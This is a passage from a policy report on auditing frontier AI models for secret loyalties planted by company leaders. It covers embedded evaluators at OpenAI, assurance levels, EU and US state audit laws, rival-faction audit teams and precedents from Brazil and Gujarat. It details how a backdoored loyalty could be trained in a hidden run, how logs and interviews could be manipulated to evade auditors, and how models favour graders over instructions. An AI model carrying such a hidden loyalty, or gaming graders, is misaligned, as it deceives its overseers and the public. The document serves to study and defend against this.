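OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who, according to Mowshowitz, were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. He says the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information-sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Two of the researchers linked their dismissal to contact with evaluators, and OpenAI denied this.

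One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked his colleagues why these negotiations were happening, and "Nobody had a good answer". All three think the November structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

They have first-hand knowledge but also a grievance, so it makes sense to check their account against the published terms, which largely support it. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an engineer who has followed the story may now hesitate to tell an assessor anything awkward, a point Mowshowitz also makes. The effect is probably strongest on people who have noticed something odd, because they risk more by talking, and they are the people an auditor most needs to hear from.

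### Why companies limit access, and what critics reply

Developers have good reasons to limit what assessors see. A spy could recruit, or a rival could hire, any of the six outsiders with access to unreleased models and training methods. Internal chat mixes technical discussion with complaints about managers and messages about sick children, and the people who wrote them did not agree to let Apollo read them. OpenAI adds that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet, and Boise State Public Radio quotes its spokesperson Gaby Raila as expecting to "deepen these relationships over time".

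Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, replies that assessors discover their blind spots by talking with employees. She finds it hard to describe people as having an employee's access when they can discuss company information only with approved colleagues and can't use Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The security argument also applies to OpenAI's own researchers, who get broader access after the company vets them. OpenAI also reviews Transluce's embedded staff in advance for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, so it could give those who pass more of the access it gives employees.

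The privacy argument is harder to answer for chat messages than for code. One compromise would be to tell staff in advance and let assessors search only the channels about training and scoring. An insider who knew about the searches would presumably move sensitive conversations elsewhere, but older messages would remain.

Critics differ in how strongly they object. Mowshowitz is glad that the assessments are happening with credible partners, since in his view nobody forced OpenAI to do anything. He quotes Nathan Calvin, who calls them reasonable collaborations if they are a first step. He also points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones objects more fundamentally that an investigation isn't independent if its subject has the final say on much of it. A pilot can be worthwhile without being independent by that standard. Legislation could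 set the terms instead, or someone other than the developer could choose the assessors.

### Looking for a loyalty to the company's own leaders

None of the four assessments sets out to find a secret loyalty. Apollo's comes closest, but it mainly tests whether models work against their developers' intentions. It might detect a loyalty to a foreign government that an engineer had secretly trained into a model, because that model would be working against OpenAI's intentions. But if the chief executive had ordered that the model be loyal to him, it would be doing what the people in charge of its training intended. An assessor could then correctly report that the model doesn't subvert its developer without checking whom it was built to serve.

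Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI has a similar gap. It found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what their graders prefer over users' instructions or the leadership's stated preferences. Those stated preferences are a sensible standard for judging whether a model is out of control, but they don't help if the concern is that the leaders have preferences they haven't stated.

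Some of the access would nonetheless be very useful for a loyalty search, above all the rewards from reinforcement learning. An auditor could collect briefings the model wrote during training, match pairs on the same task and of similar quality, and compare the scores of those that praise the chief executive with the scores of those that don't. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and typically vary by 0.2, and the auditor has 500 briefings of each kind. Treating the two groups as independent, chance would typically move the difference in average score by about

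$$0.2 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{500}} \approx 0.013.$$

A hidden bonus of 0.05 would be nearly four times that, so it should stand out. The auditor could notice it without the scoring code, but would need the code to find out where it came from. With only 20 briefings of each kind, chance alone would typically move the difference by 0.06, which would hide the bonus. An auditor would therefore want the complete reward records instead of a sample the company picked.

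METR's access to checkpoints would help if somebody planted the loyalty during the run METR is examining. If somebody planted it earlier, in fine-tuning, every checkpoint from that run would contain it. A loyalty auditor would therefore need the training data and at least one checkpoint from before the run, which is the kind of access Apollo and OpenAI are disputing.

Several of the terms are fairly harmless if a junior employee is responsible for the hidden loyalty, but much worse if the leadership is. For example, OpenAI chooses whom the evaluators interview. Honest managers looking for a rogue engineer have every reason to list that engineer's colleagues, but managers hiding a loyalty can leave off the two or three people who know about it, and no one would find the omission strange in a company of thousands.

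Giving developers time to fix security flaws before publication is standard practice, because publishing a flaw early helps attackers. When the finding is a planted loyalty, however, the delay warns the suspects, who could retrain the model, clean up the records and present the loyalty as a bug they had already fixed. Assessors could guard against this by taking digital fingerprints of the relevant checkpoints, rewards and code on their first day and storing them outside the company, if the rules allow it.

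The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models is also a serious obstacle. A chief executive who wanted a model loyal to him might have little need to release it, so Transluce could find the loyalty and be unable to tell the public.

Transluce could, however, tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. The committee will get Transluce's complete, unredacted report. Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and can then go to executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, Transluce can approach the committee directly. In an investigation of the executives, that direct route would be the most valuable term in the agreement, and an assessor would want to use it first.

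How much it is worth depends on the committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee twice formally asked for model releases to be delayed, and that committee member Zico Kolter said nobody had pushed back. The review also cites warning signs, including the events around the Hugging Face attack, that the non-profit may not be exercising the independent oversight the restructuring was meant to ensure. The requests are some evidence that the committee will stand up to the company, but an accusation that the chief executive had corrupted a model would be a much harder test.

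Full employee-level access would not solve this problem either. A leader who plants a loyalty hides it from employees first, so an assessor with an ordinary researcher's permissions might see no more than the researchers who have already missed it. To investigate the leadership, an assessor would need access that few employees have, such as the right to read executives' instructions to the training teams and to see every job that touched the production model, whoever started it.

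A more modest search could begin under the current terms. Transluce may run some of its own tests on the models it can use, read their raw reasoning, and publish results about the released ones, subject to OpenAI's redactions. It could ask a model for briefings and advice about OpenAI's leaders, then repeat the requests with other companies' leaders and check whether the answers or the reasoning change. Apollo could put the same questions to a series of checkpoints to see when a difference first appears, but its access is limited to agreed claims, so OpenAI would have to agree to add this one.

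## Assurance levels and legal powers to demand access

If OpenAI refuses to give an embedded assessor a file, the assessor can tell the public but can't make the company hand it over. Some governments have now passed laws that could force a company to do so. Researchers have also proposed a scale that rates how much an audit can prove based on what the auditors were allowed to see.

To compare these, suppose a chief executive has ordered his staff to train the company's model to be loyal to him. They did it in one fine-tuning run of about 250 chip-hours, and he has kept that run out of the records that auditors receive. The records are otherwise accurate.

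### Four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors see more, spend longer on the audit and accept fewer claims without checking them. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time | What auditors get | How they check it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with token probabilities and reasoning text; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Their own tests; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
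| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access; samples of training logs; some training data; computing records | Repeating some of the company's tests; checking that customers get the audited model; interviews across several teams | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; the training data; internal messages about safety and security; the right to examine anything | Continuous monitoring of training, releases and computing | Several million dollars a year |
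| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; full access for several independently chosen teams | Unannounced inspections; tests of the hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year |

The paper places the best current practice at AAL-1 and counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first examples. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The embedded assessments at OpenAI have since added some features of AAL-2, such as access to relevant datasets, but an AAL-2 audit examines the company's practices more broadly.

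Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a company that cheats whenever it can. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, but *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that someone who deeply distrusted the company wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

### Which level would find the missing run?

At AAL-1, the auditors would get a written statement about how the company trained the model, and would mostly have to believe it. At AAL-2, they would read samples of the logs but assume that the samples were representative and that the company wasn't deceiving them. The paper lists undisclosed training runs among the things neither level can detect.

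AAL-3 auditors could account for the company's computing power, but only down to some minimum size of run. The paper's example of an AAL-3 finding is that there were no undisclosed runs "exceeding the agreed threshold". Suppose the threshold is $10^{24}$ operations, or 0.2% of a large training run. The missing run took only about $3.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, less than 1/2,700 of the threshold, so the auditors could truthfully report that they had found no undisclosed runs above it.

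Their other powers would give them a better chance. They could read the scheduler logs, which should record even a small job, and interview the engineers who might have started it. But if the chief executive had also told administrators to delete the log entry, several people would be colluding to hide the run, and the paper warns that AAL-3 can miss sophisticated deception that involves collusion or compromised monitoring.

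AAL-4 audits are supposed to find "even relatively small hidden training runs". The company couldn't delete a log entry without leaving a trace, and a second audit team could catch what the first had missed. Rewards for whistleblowers might help most with hidden runs, because somebody had to start the run and may be willing to talk.

### Can auditors reach AAL-4 now?

In January 2026 the paper described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible with present methods. Its guess was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

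The technical gaps are large. AAL-3 already relies on cryptographic records such as proof of training, but existing methods are either open to forgery or unable to detect a small amount of extra data. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tested software that runs inside Nvidia's secure enclaves and lets an evaluator and a developer keep their secrets from each other, but only with small systems that weren't in production. AAL-4 would also require auditors to take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

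Some parts of AAL-4, however, need no new technology. A company could already allow unannounced visits, whistleblower rewards and a second audit team. These measures might expose the missing run if the engineer who started it were willing to talk, even though the audit as a whole would fall well short of AAL-4.

The auditors' assignment also needs to cover loyalties. One of the paper's four risk categories is unintended behaviour, defined as behaviour that developers and users did not intend, but the chief executive did intend this loyalty. It might instead count as intentional misuse, if the auditors are willing to treat the chief executive as a malicious actor. Ideally, they would settle that in the contract.

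The paper also suggests a way to discourage refusals that needs no new law. If a company denies access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as accounting standards already provide, and an independent party should settle disputes. This would work only if customers or regulators took the unfavourable conclusion seriously.

### What the laws provide

The table compares the main laws with a voluntary European code and a bill in the US Congress.

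| | Who can demand access | To what | Who picks the assessor | Maximum penalty, unless noted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Weights, source code, hosting machines, documents and employee-level access | The Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Nobody, but companies that sign it promise access | What evaluators need for their tests | The developer | No separate fine |
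| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Nothing | The developer, if it wants an audit | None for declining an audit |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside auditor | The company publishes its own documents and reports incidents | It requires no auditor | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
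| Federal bill (Hawley and Blumenthal) | The US Department of Energy | Code, training data, weights and details of training | The department | At least $1 million a day |

### The European Commission's power

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has the strongest power already in force. According to the Commission's *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a model if the documents it has requested are not enough to show whether the company complies with the AI Act. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

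Article 92 mentions programming interfaces and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details and lets the European Commission demand the model's weights and access to the machines that host it. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the company gives its employees. This is more than the "employee-like" access that Altman promised, because it includes permissions that only a few administrators have.

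The Commission can order the company to turn off any logging of the Commission's tests. Otherwise, an insider could study the logs. The regulation contains no explanation of how the Commission would check that the logging was off.

The Commission also chooses the outside experts. A company can object that an expert isn't independent, but it can't veto the choice. In judging independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. That could count against Apollo, METR and Transluce, which have learned a lot about OpenAI's systems through their agreements with it.

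To look for the missing run, the Commission could start with Article 91, which lets it request a company's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). It could ask for a list of every job that read an ancestor of the production model. If the company left out the chief executive's run, its answer would be incomplete, and companies face fines for incomplete or misleading answers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

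The Commission could then use Article 92 to read the scheduler and storage logs itself and compare them with the list. Its right to these logs is less explicit than its right to the weights, because the regulation names the machines that host the model, and a company may train on different ones. But some employees can presumably read the training logs, so the clause on employee-level access should cover those logs if the Commission can show that they are relevant to the evaluation. A company could still contest that in court.

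So this power could reach the missing run, but several things could prevent that. The Commission needs legal grounds for an evaluation, and it has no particular reason to begin one if nobody suspects a hidden loyalty. It can't read deleted log entries. The Act also mainly covers models that companies offer in the EU, so a version that the chief executive kept for internal use might be outside it.

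The company could also escape a fine if the Commission acts too late. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the conduct if it was continuous. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. If the company gave one misleading answer in 2027 and the Commission did nothing more until 2033, it would probably be too late to fine the company for that answer.

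The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is much weaker on this point. Signatories agree to bring in independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, with exceptions, such as when they search and find nobody qualified. The developer picks the evaluators, who mainly test what the model can do. They might notice the loyalty in the model's behaviour, but the code gives them no right to search the company's logs for a run they haven't been told about.

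### Illinois audits the company's own policy

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring yearly independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. From January 2028, each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check that it has complied with the rules on that framework.

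The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. A developer could therefore stop the auditor from taking a fingerprint of the logs off-site. The state receives only a redacted version of the final report.

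Whether the audit would reach the missing run depends on what the company has promised. Its framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including by insiders. If the company promises that two people will approve every change and that it will log each approval, the auditor has a good reason to compare the approvals with the storage logs, and might find a set of weights that nobody approved. If it promises only "appropriate controls", the auditor has much less reason to open the logs. The chief executive has a say in the framework's wording, and could argue that his own order authorised the change.

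The law may also not cover the loyalty itself. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law must also list that kind of incident, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without human oversight or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A model that slants briefings in the chief executive's favour is unlikely to qualify.

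This limits the penalty for lying. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. A false list of training runs would break the law only if it misrepresented one of those things. The law doesn't set a separate penalty for refusing to give the auditor a file, so the state's attorney general would probably have to argue that the company failed to get the required audit.

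Employees may have a better chance of exposing the run. Large developers must let staff who deal with critical safety incidents report certain dangers and violations anonymously. Every quarter, the company must share these reports with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report. That exception could matter a great deal when the accused is the chief executive. However, this channel may not cover the engineer who started the run. The law's protections for reporting to the state have similar limits, although Illinois also has a general whistleblower law.

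### California and New York

In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither forces a developer to accept an audit. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reports.

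An earlier version of SB 813 gave developers a stronger incentive to have their models certified. If an approved body had certified a model, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators removed this presumption. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but isn't conclusive. Better auditors would help an honest company that wants to find a rogue engineer, but the chief executive in this case could decline the audit, or hire a good auditor and ask about something else.

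New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also gives outside auditors no means of finding the missing run. Like California's existing AI safety law, SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but not to undergo independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois audits with this reliance on documents that developers write themselves. New York might be able to fine the company for a false statement if the run came to light some other way.

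### A federal bill, and the size of the fines

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the US Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and, on request, supply their code, weights, training data and details of how they trained the model. A request for every fine-tuning dataset and job could directly cover the missing run. As in Europe, officials would have to know what to ask for, and the company could still give them an incomplete answer.

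Illinois will let developers follow a federal law instead of its own if the federal law has equivalent requirements, including independent audits.

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is about $600 million. The Illinois maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or about 26 minutes of that company's revenue. Because the company and its shareholders bear these fines, even $600 million might not deter a chief executive who badly wanted a loyal model.

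The chief executive might worry more about the Commission's power to keep a model off the European market than about a fine, which he could pass on to his shareholders. He couldn't use the model to influence Europeans who had no access to it. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model before formal proceedings begin, if there is a serious risk to the public and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act.

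## Audit teams from rival factions and other ways to choose auditors

An auditor who can legally open any file still has to suspect something before asking for the right one. If everyone on the team admires the chief executive, or owes their job to the president, they may never test whether the model is secretly loyal to that person. One remedy is to build the team from people who distrust each other.

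1. Auditors search hardest for loyalties that would hurt their own side.
2. Rival factions have opposed interests, so each fears loyalties that the other might overlook or welcome.
3. A team that includes both factions therefore leaves fewer possible principals unexamined.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for AI audit teams from rival factions that sets rules for how parties would pick auditors, what the auditors would see and how they would settle disagreements. Several proposals come close, and there is evidence from elections and pollution control.

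### What a second faction adds

As an invented example, suppose party A's auditors catch 60% of loyalties to party B's leader but only 10% of loyalties to their own leader, and the reverse is true of party B's auditors. Each party's auditors catch 10% of loyalties to someone neither party worries about. If two auditors work independently, the chance that at least one catches the loyalty is as follows.

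| The model is loyal to | Two auditors from party A | One auditor from each party |
|---|---|---|
| Party A's leader | 19% | 64% |
| Party B's leader | 84% | 64% |
| Someone neither party fears | 19% | 19% |

The mixed team is worse at finding loyalties to party B's leader, but it does better on average across the two leaders. It is also harder to exploit, because an attacker working for party A would prefer to face two auditors from party A.

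The gain shrinks if both auditors run the same tool on the same prompts, because they will tend to miss the same things. It disappears if the developer gives them a substituted model or a doctored log. Rivals may get slightly better evidence than other auditors, though, because an engineer who wouldn't confide in an auditor hired by his employer might talk to one from the party he votes for.

### Do rivals turn up? Brazil's voting machines

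Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs the country's elections, has let outsiders inspect the source code of its voting machines since 2002, according to Jovem Pan's *CGU termina análise dos códigos-fonte dos sistemas eleitorais para 2026* (2026). Rival political parties can send inspectors, and so can the police, prosecutors, the bar association and the Brazilian Computer Society.

Suspicion alone does not make parties inspect the code. The court opened the code a year before the 2022 election instead of six months, partly in response to President Jair Bolsonaro's attacks on the voting machines. No party had come to inspect it by the time Jornal do Tocantins published *Inspeção antecipada de urnas eletrônicas é ignorada por partidos e Ministério Público*. The code for 2026 had been open for about seven months when União Brasil became the first party to inspect it, on 25 May,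 according to JD1 Notícias' *União Brasil faz primeira inspeção dos códigos-fonte das Eleições 2026 no TSE* (2026). In late August, it was still the only party on Jovem Pan's list of inspecting bodies, although that list may have been incomplete. The court's president, Nunes Marques (2026), said in *Encerramento da Cerimônia de Assinatura Digital e Lacração dos Sistemas Eleitorais* that he had specifically asked every party to do more.

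The parties may simply trust the machines. But they may also lack staff who can read the code, or each may hope that another will do the work. A party that expects to lose might prefer to complain afterwards. So a faction with a motive to search may still not do so. An AI audit that relied on rivals would probably have to pay them and give them specific tasks with deadlines.

### Sealing and surprise tests

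The Brazilian system also limits what the electoral court can change after an inspection. Court staff and representatives of the inspecting bodies digitally sign the compiled programs, as the free-expression group Artigo 19 explains in *SAIBA MAIS EP5* (2022). The court then publishes the programs' fingerprints online, according to TNOnline's *TSE conclui lacração dos sistemas eleitorais que serão usados nas eleições* (2026), and keeps copies in its safe room on media that nobody can overwrite. Anyone who later doubts a machine can compare its software with the sealed version.

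Inspecting bodies can write their own programs to check the signatures. But TSE's *Eleições Gerais de 2026* (2026) required them to submit those programs for the court's approval by 6 July, two months before the sealing. The court has a security reason to vet outside software, but it is also the body being audited, so it sees the auditors' tools in advance.

The day before the vote, parties help select machines for an integrity test, either by choosing them or by drawing lots. Officials move those machines from the polling stations to a busy public place, according to TRE-PA, the electoral court of the state of Pará. Civil society groups fill in paper ballots for the real candidates, so observers know what totals the machines should give. Whoever prepared the machines couldn't have known which ones the parties would pick. TSE (2026) defines another version, in which the test takes place at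 a polling station and volunteer voters unlock the machine with their own biometric data. That would make it harder for a rigged machine to distinguish a test from a real vote.

An AI developer could copy much of this. Each faction would calculate the fingerprint of the weights with its own software and sign it. After the developer had deposited its records, the factions would choose which stretches of training to repeat and which customers' accounts to test. But nobody can read a model's weights the way Brazil's inspectors read instructions that people wrote. There is also a greater risk of a conflict of interest, because the electoral court doesn't stand for election, while an AI company's chief executive may be the principal behind the hidden loyalty.

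### Principals that neither party fears

In the invented example, a mixed team did no better than a one-party team when neither party feared the principal. The organisers can reduce this problem by listing possible principals, asking who would be hurt by a loyalty to each one, and adding those people to the team.

| Possible principal | Who would probably search hard | Who might look away |
|---|---|---|
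| The president | The opposition party | Agencies that report to the president |
| The developer's chief executive | Rival companies and government agencies | The developer, and politicians who depend on its donations |
| A foreign state | Intelligence and military agencies | A faction friendly to that state |
| Sitting politicians in both main parties | Small parties and civil society groups | Both main parties |

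In its commentary, FAI applies this kind of reasoning to the US government, arguing that the executive branch has good reason to catch a model that favours an AI company or a foreign state, but not one that favours its own officials. Every institution that can now evaluate the leading models belongs to that branch. AI companies also depend on it for contracts, chip export licences and antitrust decisions, so a company might tilt its model towards an administration without being asked.

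FAI therefore wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive. It could be part of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, or a new body with similar protection. It would have legal authority to test the models that government offices use and would report its results to Congress. FAI thinks AI companies might cooperate, because a company pressed by an official to insert a loyalty could truthfully reply that nobody can do so undetected. That reply would be an exaggeration, since auditors have often missed planted behaviours in experiments, but even a moderate chance of exposure might deter an official from asking for a loyalty to be inserted.

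An evaluator that answers to Congress is not always a rival of the president. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that Congress has more incentive to oversee the executive when the party opposing the president controls Congress. If the majority sets the evaluator's budget and agenda, the evaluator could search less thoroughly for loyalties to the president whenever the president's party controls Congress. Giving the minority party some of the evaluator's posts and the right to order tests would help.

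Forethought's earlier report on coups would involve the parties more directly, though they would not choose the auditors. It recommends that AI projects share information about their models with legislators from all major parties, and that independent auditors get deep enough access to confirm that the information is accurate. Forethought also recommends that several independent groups test whether models follow their published rules. For a government-led AI project, the newer Forethought essay suggests compulsory outside audits and governing boards with several stakeholders. It warns that legislatures often lack access and capacity, which could leave a party's nominees dependent on whatever officials chose to tell them.

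Factions can also collude. Two parties that each found something embarrassing about the other might agree to drop both findings. Such a deal is fragile, because either side could gain by breaking it. Tacit collusion is more stable. Both main parties might be content with a model that slightly favours sitting politicians over newcomers, and they could leave it alone without ever discussing it. Including auditors from outside the parties would help, as would publishing a list of the principals that the team tested for.

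### Checking one company's model with another's

Dave Banerjee suggests using the rivalry between AI companies, because he thinks a single principal is unlikely to infiltrate every leading company at once. A government that suspected one company could give the same problem to Claude, Gemini and GPT and have each model check the others' work.

Suppose each of three models has a 5% chance of a secret loyalty, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of them have one is

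$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%,$$

and those two might well serve different principals. So a loyal model would nearly always be outnumbered.

But the chance that at least one of the three is secretly loyal to somebody is 14%, compared with 5% for a government that uses a single model. This matters if a minority of the models can do damage before anyone reacts. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that a coup could succeed with 10% of AI systems secretly loyal if the other 90% did nothing in response. The honest models therefore need instructions agreed in advance for what to do when they detect something wrong.

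Honest models also often give different answers from one another, mostly for reasons unrelated to loyalty. A loyalty triggered by a password would produce no differences until someone typed the password.

Banerjee sees two situations in which the method would fail. In the first, a single actor compromises every company. This might not require several break-ins if several developers trained on the same tainted dataset, since Draganov and colleagues' poisoned data affected models from different companies. In the second, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not, one company gets so far ahead that no rival's model can check its work. Forethought makes the related point that a single national AI project would leave no comparable models to monitor its systems.

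### False accusations, leaks and deadlock

Auditors who badly want to find a loyalty will sometimes report one that doesn't exist. Suppose that in the earlier example of 2,000 models, the 100 loyal ones are each loyal to the leader of party A or party B. One auditor from each party examines every model, with the detection rates given above, and each auditor wrongly accuses 5% of the honest models. The outcome depends on the rule for making an accusation official.

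| Rule | Loyal models accused | Honest models accused |
|---|---|---|
| Either auditor can accuse | 64 | 185 |
| Both auditors must agree | 6 | 5 |
| Either can accuse, and a neutral team then retests | 58 | 9 |

The last row assumes that the neutral team confirms 90% of the correct accusations and 5% of the wrong ones.

Requiring both auditors to agree would be a serious mistake, because each faction could veto findings about its own leader, and the mixed team would then catch far fewer loyalties than one party's auditor working alone. If either auditor can accuse without a retest, nearly three quarters of the accusations are wrong, and the public will soon stop listening. A retest is much easier than the original search, because the accuser can be required to name the principal and the activation condition, and Lamerton and Roger's auditors did best when they knew both.

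Records that everyone accepted in advance also help settle accusations. After Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election, his Liberal Party petitioned the electoral court. The reply, *Resposta Tecnica ao Requerimento do Partido Liberal* (2022), explains how to identify an individual voting machine. Each machine has a physical inventory number, and officials load the software for its polling section in a public ceremony that generates an identifying code. Someone who trusted neither the party nor the court could check their claims against those records. Fingerprints and logs deposited before an audit would serve the same purpose in a dispute over an AI model.

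Leaks are harder to prevent. If each auditor has a 2% chance of leaking something in a year, a team of six has an 11% chance of at least one leak and a team of twelve has a 22% chance. Party nominees also have a motive to leak that ordinary auditors lack, because a half-checked rumour about the other side's leader could be politically useful before an election. FAI adds that evaluation is "dual-use", since the access that lets a government check a model also lets it influence the model's behaviour. A faction that joins the audit to look for its rival's loyalty might learn how to plant its own. Auditors should therefore be able to read and retrain copies of the model, but not alter the version that customers use.

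Nuclear arms inspectors and their host countries distrust each other in a similar way. The host fears that a radiation detector will reveal the design of its warheads, while the inspectors fear that the host has rigged the detector. To address both fears, the two sides can examine the detector beforehand and have it display only a simple result, such as "match" or "no match". The inspectors can also pick two identical copies at random, use one and take the other apart. Rival audit teams could treat the computers that run their tests the same way. The developer would check them for leaks, and each faction would check them for tampering.

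### The Gujarat trial

A government can remove auditors' reasons to please the company they audit, instead of recruiting auditors who are hostile to it. Economists tested this on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where those with high pollution potential have needed a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant in the study chose and paid the private firm that audited it. The rules already barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, an audit often cost less than taking the pollution readings would have.

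Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
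- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

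Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (nine in the first year, 15 in the second). The improvement persisted when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two sets of rules, so the new rules didn't merely attract more honest firms.

The trial can't show how much each rule contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Random assignment might have done little without the other rules. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules support each other, because without repeat readings a plant could pay the auditor on the side, and without random assignment a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business. They also found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

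The repeat readings would be the hardest part to copy in AI audits. A college can sample the same chimney two weeks later, but no instrument measures a model's true loyalty. A regulator could instead secretly include models with a planted loyalty among those the auditors examine, and pay the auditors partly by how many they classify correctly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this type, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. The regulator would also have to include honest models, because otherwise auditors could earn the bonus by accusing every model. The British auditors in the game on deliberate underperformance were already too ready to suspect honest models.

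### Who should choose?

| Who chooses the auditors | Most useful when the culprit is | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | An outsider or a junior employee | The leaders can pick auditors who won't suspect them | The embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| A regulator | The developer's leadership | The government may itself be the principal | The European Commission's outside experts |
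| A lottery | Anyone who would pick a lenient auditor | The pool may be small, or share a blind spot | Gujarat |
| Rival factions | A leader of one of the factions | They may not turn up, and may not fear the principal | Brazil |

A lottery is easy to combine with the other methods. Suppose three of ten qualified auditors would go easy on the developer. A developer that knows this can choose one of the three, whereas a lottery picks one of them 30% of the time. If the lottery draws two auditors, the chance that both are lenient is one in 15. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but only a handful of organisations can audit the leading AI models, and several already work with OpenAI. State registries of AI auditors may eventually provide a larger pool.

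The most promising arrangement is probably a mix of methods. Each faction would nominate several qualified people, a lottery would choose auditors from each list, and a central fund would pay those chosen. A regulator could add members to the team to look for loyalties to companies and foreign states.

The team's members would still need equal access. Each should get the same files on the same day, directly from the systems that hold them. A developer that lets party A's auditor inspect the weights but lets party B's auditor only chat with the model is in effect choosing which loyalties the team will find.

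The factions should also use separate tools, and keep their prompts and results secret from each other and from the developer until they have finished. Somebody has to make sure that the tools can't copy the weights out of the building, and a neutral security team could do that without showing the tools to the developer. This would avoid the weakness in Brazil's approval rule.

Finally, each faction needs the right to publish a dissent on a fixed date, including what it asked for and didn't get. Someone other than the developer should decide what to redact. Neither side could then block a report by refusing to sign it, and readers could see who had signed what. Readers should give more weight to a clean result from the side that would gain most from a scandal. In the invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is loyal to party A's leader. A clean report from party A's auditor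 would lower that to 4.5%, whereas one from party B's auditor would lower it to 2.1%.
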